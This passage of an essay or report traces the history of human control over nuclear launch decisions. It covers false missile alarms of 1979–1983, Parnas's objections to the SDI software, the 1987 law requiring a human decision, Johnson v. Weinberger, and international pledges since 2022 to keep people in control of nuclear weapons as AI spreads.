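Six days later, the false missile indications lasted much longer. The main sources are Hart and Goldwater; Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980); and a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*. They disagree on some details, and the times below mostly follow Podvig's reconstruction.

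| Time (a.m., Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 200 |
| 2:27 | The duty controller there sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | The display has cleared; the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | The display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
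| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference; the screen then shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
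| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and Strategic Air Command ends its alert a minute later |

The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other centers a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. This explains the counts of 2, 200 and 2,020 missiles but, as Podvig notes, not the 9,000 in May. The chip was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's conclusions after the computers had analyzed the sensor data. NORAD's own display got its information by a different route, so the officers there never saw the false missiles, and they had no way to see what the other centers were receiving.

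The officers had good reasons to doubt the displays. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and the displays at different centers showed different attacks. According to Hart and Goldwater, staff at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Brown told Carter that the officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning, because the same boards that showed the computer's totals also showed that the sensors had detected nothing.

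It is harder to explain why the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference 24 minutes into the incident. Hart and Goldwater say the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous", since NORAD had called the information false nine minutes earlier. The conference also set off a standing procedure at Pacific Command, whose airborne command post took off. It stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

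### June 6 and the test data of November 1979

NORAD then returned its computers to their June 3 configuration to reproduce the error, and added software that was supposed to catch it. On the afternoon of June 6 the error came back and the software didn't stop it. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and the Pentagon ended its conference after about two minutes. Strategic Air Command ended its alert 13 minutes later. That day, Odom told Brzezinski that the information was "almost identical" to that of June 3 (White House, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, 1980).

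The alarm of November 9, 1979, was much more convincing. Engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly what had gone wrong. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him.

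Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the displays showed an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and missiles. The warning did not look like a local glitch because the same error appeared at several command centers. *False Alarm*, a memo to the president about the incident, confirms that the system was designed to pass such warnings on automatically. An officer who took the other screens as confirmation would have been counting one piece of evidence several times.

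Accounts differ on how long people believed the false attack was real. NORAD's briefers told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm. But the National Security Archive later published documents showing that after eight minutes, with 1,400 missiles on the screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. The briefers had an obvious reason to reassure a senator. If the documents are right, the officers judged well in June 1980, when the numbers made no sense, but much less well when the false attack was realistic.

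Robert Gates, who had worked on the White House national security staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates and the National Security Archive's 2012 collection connect the call to November 9, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November 9 alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The hour and the numbers fit June 3, 1980, much better, and Odom did listen to the conference that night. The story is second-hand, and Gates may have combined two events.

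If the story about Brzezinski is broadly true, he believed the warning until better data from other machines stopped him from acting on it, so the story doesn't show human judgment correcting a machine. PBS argues that the satellites' most important job was to reassure leaders that they were not under attack, and on June 3 the satellites and radars did so correctly. A computer that compared the outgoing message with the sensor data could have found the fault faster than the officers did.

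### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, enough for the computer to issue a "missile attack" warning. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the satellites' command center, south of Moscow. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm the launches, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false. (The operators' access to a picture is hard to square with Ryabikhin's statement that designers had dropped the visual channel.)

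Podvig recounts that Petrov had other reasons as well. A surprise attack seemed unlikely, even in a tense year. Petrov said in an interview, quoted in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, that the Americans would not begin a nuclear war with "only five missiles". The military had accepted the satellite system for service only nine months before, and it was known to give false alarms. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds, and investigators later found that the system's software had mishandled the difficult lighting.

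Podvig thinks the danger in the Petrov incident is "somewhat exaggerated". Petrov is usually said to have prevented a nuclear war by keeping the warning from his superiors, but the alarm apparently went to the General Staff automatically, followed by his assessment. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and Podvig has found no evidence that anyone there was ready to believe this one or act on it. Even if the leaders had believed it, they could at most have sent the preliminary command at that stage, which launched nothing, and waited for explosions. According to one Russian-sourced list, *c3i false alarms*, no false warning ever left the early-warning system. That contradicts Podvig on how far the alarm traveled, but it would make the danger even smaller.

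Podvig's argument depends on Soviet leaders following their own procedure in an emergency, and nobody knows whether they would have. It is still more persuasive than the popular story, which assumes that everyone above Petrov would have accepted a report of five missiles. Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, treat the same incident as a case of human judgment under uncertainty, though they acknowledge that experts disagree about which incidents were close calls. Both readings can be right, since Petrov judged well and other safeguards would probably have worked if he had not.

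Petrov's reasoning also had a weakness, because an attacker who knew that officers dismissed warnings of only a few missiles could begin by firing a few at command centers. His rule was still a good one because such an attack was improbable.

### A training run, a stray order and a Norwegian rocket

Other Soviet alarms came from mistakes by people. On January 13, 1978, a senior party official visited a radar site in the Far East. To show how the system worked, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The training data depicted a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command center canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a computer processed calibration data, the stored path of an American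 missile, as if it were real. No one started the retaliation procedure in response to either alarm.

In the mid-1970s a malfunction automatically sent the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. It reached about thirty command centers. One division obeyed, but all the others recognized the order as a mistake and ignored it.

This was a good result, but an uncomfortable one for a military that needed its orders followed, because only one center had obeyed the standard procedure. Officers willing to disregard an order that looks wrong may also disregard a real one, which is one reason a government might prefer a machine.

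People often cite January 25, 1995, as the day a Russian president came closest to a nuclear launch decision. A Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. The rocket was much larger than any previously launched from the site. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar's operators probably never got the message. The next day President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear command terminal to talk to military leaders.

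Podvig doubts this. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the launch. If Podvig is right, there is no confirmed case of a false alarm making an American or Russian head of state decide whether to launch.

Duty officers and commanders handled all the well-documented false alarms. They judged whether a warning was genuine, and none of them had to decide whether to retaliate. This matters for the reliability explanation because their success supports having people evaluate warnings, but it is weaker evidence that a person should give the final order, since no one was tested in that role.

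### Which came first

The famous alarms came years after Truman's 1945 order, so they cannot explain how human control began. Presidential authority was well established by October 1960, when a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. Officers quickly realized the report was false.

A defender of the reliability explanation can answer that officials did not need a famous alarm to distrust the machines, as the Planning Board's doubts in 1960 show. NICAP's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started* describes a later failure, on the night of November 24, 1961, when Strategic Air Command lost all contact with NORAD and the warning radars. The links supposedly ran along independent routes, so either an enemy had cut them or they had all failed together. More false warnings came during the Cuban missile crisis, and the public knew almost nothing about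 them for decades.

Early distrust could therefore have helped to keep people in charge, even though it did not put them there. The later alarms should then have strengthened that distrust, but they seem to have had little effect even on the plans for firing quickly. The United States kept its new option to launch under attack after the October radar error, the simulated attack and the three failures of May and June, all of which happened within the option's first nine months.

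### Repairs

After the June alarms, American officials mostly repaired the equipment. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report, added error checks, and installed a display of what it was sending to the other centers. It also built a separate site for testing software. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm but was told there was no money. The GAO audit *NORAD's Missile Warning System* attributes the problems to poor management and an attempt to make inadequate computers do the job.

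The command centers also began keeping a voice line open at all times to identify false displays quickly, and the Joint Chiefs redefined the conferences. Brown wrote to Carter about reinforcing the "human safeguards" and warned in a later memo that a malfunction might someday cause another false alert. Hart and Goldwater recommended that the officers who assess an attack stay separate from those who respond to it.

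None of these measures changed who could order a launch. The principle explanation predicts this, but this is weak evidence for it, because a president already held the authority and a false alarm gave nobody a reason to take it away. A government that planned to trust its computers one day would also have made the same repairs.

The Soviet Union may be an exception. If Danilevich's story about the geese is right, unreliable sensors did affect who made the decision there, although the effect was to add people to a decision that people already made.

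### The usefulness of distrust

Podvig thinks the poor reputation of Soviet warning systems made them safer. Operators knew that the satellites and radars often went wrong, so they treated a strange signal as a malfunction until something confirmed that the signal was real. Petrov might have been less skeptical of a system that had worked perfectly for twenty years.

A better system could therefore be more dangerous in one respect. Suppose an old system gives 100 serious false alarms over some period, and officers reject 99 of them. A new system gives only ten over the same period, but officers trust it more and reject only eight. They now accept two false alarms instead of one, even though the new system gives a tenth as many. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether people's trust really grows this fast.

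Some extra trust in a better system is justified, since its warnings are more likely to be real. Distrust also carries a risk. An officer who has seen 149 possible threats in a year come to nothing will probably be right to dismiss the 150th, but would be just as inclined to dismiss a real one. Brown had this risk in mind when he told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause "a real alarm to be ignored". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had complained after the November alarm of a "complacency" about handling false alerts.

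Better machines might make people worse at catching the machines' errors, which would weaken the case for keeping people in charge only because they catch those errors.

### Following the checklist

Podvig draws a bleaker lesson from June 1980, that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, yet they held conferences, started bomber engines and launched an aircraft because their procedures required it. On June 6 everyone knew the system was showing false missiles, and the crews still ran to their bombers. Podvig suggests that a checklist option for not trusting the machine at all would have helped.

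Hart and Goldwater saw the same events as a success. In their view, the human part of the system "correctly evaluated" the false information and prevented any irrevocable step. They called it prudent to start the bombers' engines, because bombers have only minutes to escape and starting an engine does not send them to war. This is a fair defense, since it makes sense to take a small, reversible precaution on weak evidence, and an officer who follows a checklist that far would not necessarily follow it to a launch. But their defense doesn't explain the threat assessment conference, or why Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon had closed its conference on June 6.

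The senators worried instead about whether officers confused by false data could still recognize a real attack that came just afterwards. They asked whether any checklist could cover every situation, and whether training gave officers the right balance between procedure and judgment. Podvig replies that procedure influences judgment. Officers who have learned that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, perhaps after feeding false data into their computers, will still assume this when they decide for themselves.

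Podvig still thinks it is vital to keep people involved, but would expect little from an operator who cannot conclude that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. A person adds something to a machine only if they are able and willing to say that its output makes no sense. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should not alert the bombers until they had compared NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors. That instruction would probably have prevented both scrambles, but a computer could have followed it just as well.

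## What Congress and the courts said about computers and missiles in the 1980s

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to better equipment, but not to a debate about who should decide. Congress took up that question later in the decade because of a plan to shoot missiles down. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. Shooting down a missile is different from retaliating for one, but there would be even less time to do it, so the program's planners had to ask how much a computer could do without permission.

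### Less time than a president needs

The best time to destroy a long-range missile is the *boost phase*, when its engines burn for a few minutes at most. The missile is then easy to see and still carries all its warheads and decoys. It releases them in the *post-boost phase*, which gives the defense many more targets. A press article in White House files released by the Reagan Library (2025) described an attack that might begin with more than 2,000 land-based missiles at once. To destroy many of them early, a defense would have to act "literally within seconds".

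A president deciding whether to retaliate might have about thirteen minutes. A defense against missiles in their boost phase would have to fire before NORAD's radars had found them, using satellite data alone, without the second kind of sensor that officials relied on to catch mistakes. The president's only possible role would be to give permission in advance.

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, later concluded much the same about interceptors based on land or at sea. The commander on site would need authority from national leaders to fire as soon as sensors detected a missile. This is predelegation for a defensive weapon. It still leaves the decision to an officer, so a shortage of time doesn't necessarily mean that a computer must decide. But the officer would have only seconds and would know little beyond what the computer reported.

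### Parnas's case against the software

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, made the most detailed argument against trusting computers with this job. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reports that the SDI office had asked him to join a panel, at $1,000 a day, on the computers that would manage a battle. Parnas resigned on June 28, 1985, and sent the office eight short papers explaining why. He did not object to military work in general and had consulted on a good deal of it.

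*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins with a difference between software and most other engineering. In a traditional machine, a small change in the input usually causes a small change in the output, so engineers can trust the machine to work under conditions between the ones they have tested. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change can have a huge effect. (In June 1980, a few wrong digits had changed a missile count from zero to 2,020.) Computer chips have many states too, but engineers build them from repeated small parts that they can test completely. Software has little such repetition.

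Programmers therefore make software reliable by testing it, letting people use it, and repairing what breaks. Parnas recalled that the Navy sent programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

Nobody could test a missile defense under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for, and that war would be too short for anyone to repair the software or, in most cases, to intervene. The programmers would have to guess what Soviet missiles and decoys looked like to a sensor, and the Soviet Union could change them on the day of the attack. Parnas wrote that "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system".

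The attack would also destroy parts of the network, and nobody could predict which parts. Parnas had seen software keep working after such losses only when past experience showed which failures to expect, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack.

Parnas then considered technologies that might rescue the project. Much of the AI of the time consisted of rules that programmers had collected from human experts. Parnas found that these rules contradicted one another and missed cases, and that programmers kept adding new ones until nobody could predict what the program would do. He also doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so missile defense might have no experts to copy.

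Mathematical proof looked more promising, but the proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines. They also showed only that a program met its specification, and nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a trustworthy one. Parnas said he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect twenty years of research to change this.

Parts of the argument are out of date. Engineers can now prove much larger programs correct, and most modern AI learns from data instead of following rules supplied by experts. The points about testing and specifications have lasted better because they depend on how rare and unpredictable nuclear attacks are.

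Parnas worried mostly that the defense would fail in a real attack, though software that nobody can test might also open fire by mistake. He mentioned the lack of time for human intervention as one more reason to distrust the software, and did not argue that a person ought to make the decision. His objection clearly fits the reliability explanation, but it also makes that explanation harder to test. If nobody can ever show that the software is reliable enough, a government that cares only about reliability will keep people in charge indefinitely, and will look to outsiders as if it were acting on principle.

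### Replies to Parnas

Some computer scientists thought Parnas was too pessimistic. SAILDART (1985), an archive of computer files from Stanford's AI laboratory, includes a draft reply to the software critics. The draft belonged to John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. The drafters conceded that the work might be difficult and require new ways of testing programs, but thought "a determined effort by first class people" had excellent chances of success. They also accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI, a charge that is hard to sustain against someone with Parnas's experience. A note in the draft credits Jastrow, a supporter of SDI, with the better argument that programmers had already tackled problems of similar length and complexity. But Parnas could answer that those programmers had been able to test their systems in use.

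*Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that supported SDI, proposes testing the software with exhaustive simulated attacks. The computer would have to treat each simulation as real because it cannot distinguish one from an actual attack. For the same reason, a test at NORAD produced the false alarm of November 1979. Simulations would find many errors, but they would include only the kinds of attack that somebody had thought of, and Parnas was most worried about unanticipated attacks.

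Other supporters accepted that software had firm limits and wanted engineers to design the weapons and the software together, to make the software's task easier. This was probably the strongest reply, although these supporters promised only a simpler system, not one that anybody could fully test.

The dispute reached a wider public in 1985, when Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* warned that reliable software for such a defense "may be impossible". Congress ordered its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study whether anyone could meet the software requirements of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). By 1992 the government had scaled the program back to a defense against limited strikes, but auditors still counted the battle-management software among its unsolved problems, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative*.

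### A law that required a human decision

In a defense law of December 4, 1987, Congress also barred federal agencies from planning, funding or otherwise supporting the development of control systems that would let a strategic defense fire on missiles in the boost or post-boost phase "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The provision, Section 224, is headed "SDI Architecture To Require Human Decision Making" and appears in a note to the U.S. Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2010).

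The word "affirmative" means that somebody has to say yes. A system that fired unless an operator stopped it would not qualify, nor would a countdown like the one in the original plan for Perimeter.

The rule is loose in other ways. An "appropriate" authority could be the president, a general or a junior officer at a console. The person must "initiate" the firing, but the software could perhaps choose the targets afterwards, so that one decision covered 2,000 missiles. Congress set no minimum time for the decision and did not require the person to have any information beyond the software's report. An officer who pressed the button every time the computer recommended firing would arguably have met the requirement.

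The rule also covered less than its heading might suggest. It did not apply to defenses that attack warheads later in flight, and it did not mention nuclear missiles, so a system that launched a retaliatory strike automatically would not have violated it. Congress may have thought the president's control of those missiles was beyond question, or it may have been regulating only the program it was considering at the time.

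The 1987 law would require a person to give the order even if the computer were flawless. Congress made no exception for a system that had proved reliable, although it has made such exceptions elsewhere. In 2008, for example, it blocked money for deploying missile interceptors in Europe until the defense secretary certified that realistic flight tests had shown the interceptors had a high probability of working.

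This is good evidence for the principle explanation, but the section doesn't state Congress's reasons. A legislator who agreed with Parnas might have supported an absolute rule because the software would never be good enough, and could have expected a later Congress to change the law if that proved wrong. The same act also barred the Pentagon from deploying any antimissile system without a further law, so some members may mainly have wanted to slow SDI down. And because no boost-phase defense existed, Congress gave up no protection at the time by requiring a human decision, so the rule doesn't show how much it would have given up to keep a person involved.

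Congress later repealed several related provisions, including the deployment ban in 1996, but there is no record that it repealed this one. The provision now appears as a note in the U.S. Code under *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget*, where the editors have replaced its text with a past-tense summary, as they have for many old provisions. It may still be in force. It has had little to apply to, because no American boost-phase system had got past development, according to Williams (2022) in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*. But the old rule could matter again, because a 2017 law, which the U.S. Code still prints in full, ordered work on space-based interceptors that could hit missiles in the boost phase. A newer provision, in the U.S. Code's *Missile Defense*, reserves decisions to intercept missiles for federal officials and members of the armed forces, but its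 purpose is to keep private companies out.

### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a Californian with a background in computers, sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger over launch on warning, which had been an option in the American nuclear war plan since 1979. Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued an early appeal in July 1985 before three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An unofficial transcript of the hearing survives as the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985).

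Brisson argued that launching on warning in peacetime would be unconstitutional for two reasons. It would start a war before Congress could declare one, and the president would be unlawfully "delegating his power to a computer". When a judge asked whether Congress could fix the problem by approving the policy, Brisson said that approval would resolve only the first objection. Johnson's position was therefore a legal version of the principle explanation, since it held that even the president and Congress together could not give the decision to a machine, however accurate.

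Johnson also relied heavily on false alarms, and attached Hart and Goldwater's report to the complaint. A plaintiff in an American federal court has to show some injury, and the false alarms were meant to show that launch on warning put Johnson in danger. The argument about delegation was meant to show that launch on warning was illegal. Someone who objects on principle may therefore have to discuss unreliable computers before a court will consider the objection.

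John Penrose, the government's lawyer, said the issue was whether a court should be considering launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He added that a missile from a submarine might hit Washington within three minutes. He did not think the Constitution prevented the government from preparing to respond to an attack that killed its leaders.

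One judge restated Johnson's theory as a claim that if no human being took part in the final decision, adopting the system was "in itself a decision to engage in nuclear combat". The judge meant that this might require Congress's approval. But the government could also use the idea to answer the charge of delegation, because a president who switched on such a system would have made the decision in advance, much as presidents did when they authorized commanders to retaliate. The court would then have had to explain why a general can carry out an advance decision but a computer can't.

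Johnson's factual claim was weaker than his legal one. As far as anyone outside the government knew, the American procedure still required an order from the president. The judges had to take Johnson's allegations as true at that stage, so nobody presented evidence about what the computers would do. Johnson had a better case that a president with a few minutes could do little more than approve the computer's conclusion, but that is an objection to how little time the president would have.

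The Ninth Circuit rejected a later appeal in *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988). By then Johnson was also arguing that launch on warning threatened his life and property without due process of law. A lower court had dismissed the case as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. The appeals judges upheld the dismissal, but did so because Johnson lacked *standing*, the personal stake in a dispute that entitles someone to sue. They considered the effects of nuclear strategy on him speculative, and he shared the danger with everyone else. His knowledge of computers did not give him standing. The judges thought such complaints belonged with the elected branches, and they did not decide whether a president may give the launch decision to a machine.

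Under this reasoning, it is hard to see who could bring such a case, because the danger before a launch is hypothetical and everyone shares it. After a mistaken launch, many people would have a personal injury, but there would probably be no court to hear their claims.

### Why air defenses may fire by themselves

During the 1985 hearing, a judge asked whether Johnson's objection covered missiles meant to intercept other missiles. Brisson said it did not and that the claim excluded Star Wars. Johnson objected to computers launching weapons "aimed to destroy and kill rather than intercept". Two years later, Congress required a human decision for some interceptors but did not mention nuclear missiles.

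The armed forces had already made much progress toward letting computers fire at aircraft and missiles. CNAS (2021), a defense research group, traces this back to SAGE, an American air-defense network of the 1950s. At first, human operators ordered the weapons to attack, but later the system could send updates to the weapons without a person in between. The United States eventually deployed weapons that could carry out every step of an attack by themselves. The Army's Patriot batteries and the Navy's Aegis ships both have automatic modes.

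Commanders accept these modes even though they know a defense system can shoot down the wrong aircraft. CNA (2018), another defense research organization, notes that military leaders worry about friendly fire and civilian deaths from weapons that make their own decisions.

Suppose an incoming missile would kill 200 sailors on a ship, and a mistaken shot would kill the two crew members of a friendly aircraft. Under the formula for when to fire early, counting only lives, the ship should fire if the chance of a real attack is above about 1%. If the aircraft might be an airliner with 300 people aboard, the threshold rises to 60%. For a nuclear launch, where a mistaken war might be 100 times as bad as the loss from waiting, it is 99%. A sensor good enough for the first case could be far too unreliable for the last, so the stakes can explain why governments treat these weapons differently even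 if their sensors are equally good.

Time doesn't explain the difference nearly as well. A ship may have only seconds to stop a missile, but a boost-phase defense would also have only seconds, and Congress still required a person to decide. A mistake by that defense could destroy a harmless Soviet rocket and look like the start of a war. Testing probably matters too. Crews can try out an air defense against practice targets and correct its errors, something Parnas said nobody could do with SDI.

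Even people who want stricter human control accept automatic defenses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills, so that the operator does not become a rubber stamp. It exempts defensive systems that have to react quickly.

If governments let machines fire at aircraft with people inside, they can't believe that a person must make every decision to kill. The principle explanation must therefore apply only to decisions as grave as starting or fighting a nuclear war. A supporter of the reliability explanation can answer that higher stakes only raise the standard a machine must meet.

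## What governments have pledged since 2022

Seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons have said publicly that people should keep control of them. Most of these statements date from 2022 or later. In 2021 a commission advising the American government on AI recommended that the leading nuclear states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons".

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording of nearly all these commitments. The wording matters because a pledge that covers only the decision to launch would still allow machines to assess whether an attack is under way, advise the leader and carry out the decision.

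| Commitment | Reason given | Steps covered | Would it lapse if machines improved? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, August 2022 | None | Informing and executing decisions | No such condition | Policy statement |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | None | The same, including decisions to stop using nuclear weapons | No such condition | Policy that a new administration can replace |
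| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | None, though the leaders also discussed the risks of military AI | The decision | No such condition | Joint political statement |
| US defense authorization act, December 2024 | None beyond protecting a "principle" | Execution | No such condition | Statement of policy in a statute, without a penalty |
| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | Human responsibility; preventing unauthorized actions | "Relevant weapons systems" | No such condition | Policy statement |
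| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Technical faults; less human control; less time | The whole command system | No; it applies until nuclear weapons are eliminated | Not binding |
| US report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, May 2026 | None | Informing and executing decisions | No; "in all cases" | Policy statement |
| Russia's report on the same treaty, 2026 | None | "Nuclear weapons" in general | No such condition | Policy statement |

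None of these commitments includes a condition that would end it once machines became accurate enough. The principle explanation predicts this, but the drafters may have had other reasons for leaving such a condition out.

### The wording of 2022

Britain's defense AI strategy of June 2022 promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however Britain used AI in its strategic systems. This pledge rests almost purely on the principle of political command. It keeps politicians in control but leaves open how much of the work below them a machine may do.

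In August, the United States, Britain and France went further in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In October, the US Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, repeated most of this pledge, but used the phrase "in the loop" for the human role and specified that the decisions were the president's.

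The word "informing" makes this the broadest of the national pledges, because the information a president receives includes the assessment of an attack. But the pledge doesn't specify what the person has to do. An officer who watches a screen while software labels a track as a missile and one who spends five minutes comparing raw data from two sensors are both involved in informing the president.

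In 2012, the Pentagon defined a human as "in the loop" of a weapon system if an operator must select and authorize the specific targets, and "on the loop" if the operator can only step in to stop an automated action. This definition works for firing a weapon but is much less helpful for assessing a warning, where there is no target to authorize and a person's contribution may be to doubt what the machine reports. The Arms Control Association notes that governments have not agreed on any definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations.

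### A clause that disappeared

On February 16, 2023, the State Department unveiled a declaration on the military use of AI, which it hoped other countries would endorse. According to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, the declaration stated that "States should maintain human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions, using the language of the 2022 paper. The declaration no longer included the nuclear clause by November 1, when Vice President Harris announced that 32 countries had endorsed it. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) describes the final version as a set of nonbinding commitments.

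There appears to be no published official explanation for the clause's removal. CNAS (2024) confirmed the removal and urged the United States to find "a suitable consensus" on nuclear weapons, which suggests that the clause had stood in the way of agreement. The most likely explanation is that American diplomats wanted more signatures, but this is only a guess. Most of the countries they were courting had no nuclear weapons, and some may have seen no reason to take a position on how other countries controlled theirs.

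It is less likely that Washington had changed its mind about human control. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment. The News International quoted him calling it "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour" and reported that he said a statement by all five recognized nuclear powers would be welcome. That September, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, the United States endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that contained nearly the same nuclear clause.

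About 60 countries endorsed the blueprint. Only three of the five recognized nuclear powers were among them, again the United States, Britain and France, according to a 2025 policy briefing from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. China took part in the summit but did not sign, Computing reported in *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*.

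### One sentence from Biden and Xi

Two months later, on November 16, 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was narrower than the earlier pledge because it didn't mention informing or executing that decision. The narrower scope may explain why China accepted this sentence and not the Seoul text, but China may also have preferred to deal with Washington directly.

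The Biden-Xi sentence would allow software to assess an attack, recommend a response and transmit the order, as long as a person made the decision after the recommendation and before the order was sent. It might also permit automatic retaliation, because a leader who switched on such a system in a crisis could claim to have made the decision in advance, much as one of the judges suggested in Clifford Johnson's case.

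The 2022 wording is harder to get around this way. If people must be involved in *executing* a decision as well as making it, a president cannot switch on a machine and leave it to fire days later.

### What Congress wrote

Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the government carries out a president's decision on nuclear use. "Positive" serves the same purpose here as "affirmative" in the 1987 law on missile defense.

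The provision assumes that the president makes the decision, and it protects the human role in carrying that decision out. The quoted principle doesn't restrict what the president may rely on beforehand, so a president could follow an AI system's assessment completely and still comply, as long as officers then carried out the order.

Section 1638 has modest legal force because it declares a policy and uses the word "should", whereas the 1987 law barred federal agencies from funding the systems it covered. A bill introduced in 2023 would have banned federal spending on autonomous nuclear launch systems, but Congress chose the weaker policy statement in 2024. It is rather odd that Congress used stronger language about shooting down missiles than about launching them. Perhaps members thought a ban was unnecessary because nobody was proposing to automate a launch. As of July 2026, the Arms Control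 Association still cited Section 1638 as Congress's position and listed no later statute.

### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico took the question to the UN General Assembly in 2025. The Assembly's Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

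Most of the reasons this text gives concern performance, and someone who accepts only the reliability explanation could have voted for all of it. The Assembly worried that AI could malfunction, be hacked, produce "hallucinations" (false outputs that look plausible), distort decisions or leave people less time to act. Any of these could lead to an unintended launch.

Yet the demand has no exception for a machine that overcomes these faults, and it applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". The Assembly called some of the limitations "inherent", so its members may have thought such an exception would never apply.

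The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that none of the nuclear-armed states voted for it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six opposed it.

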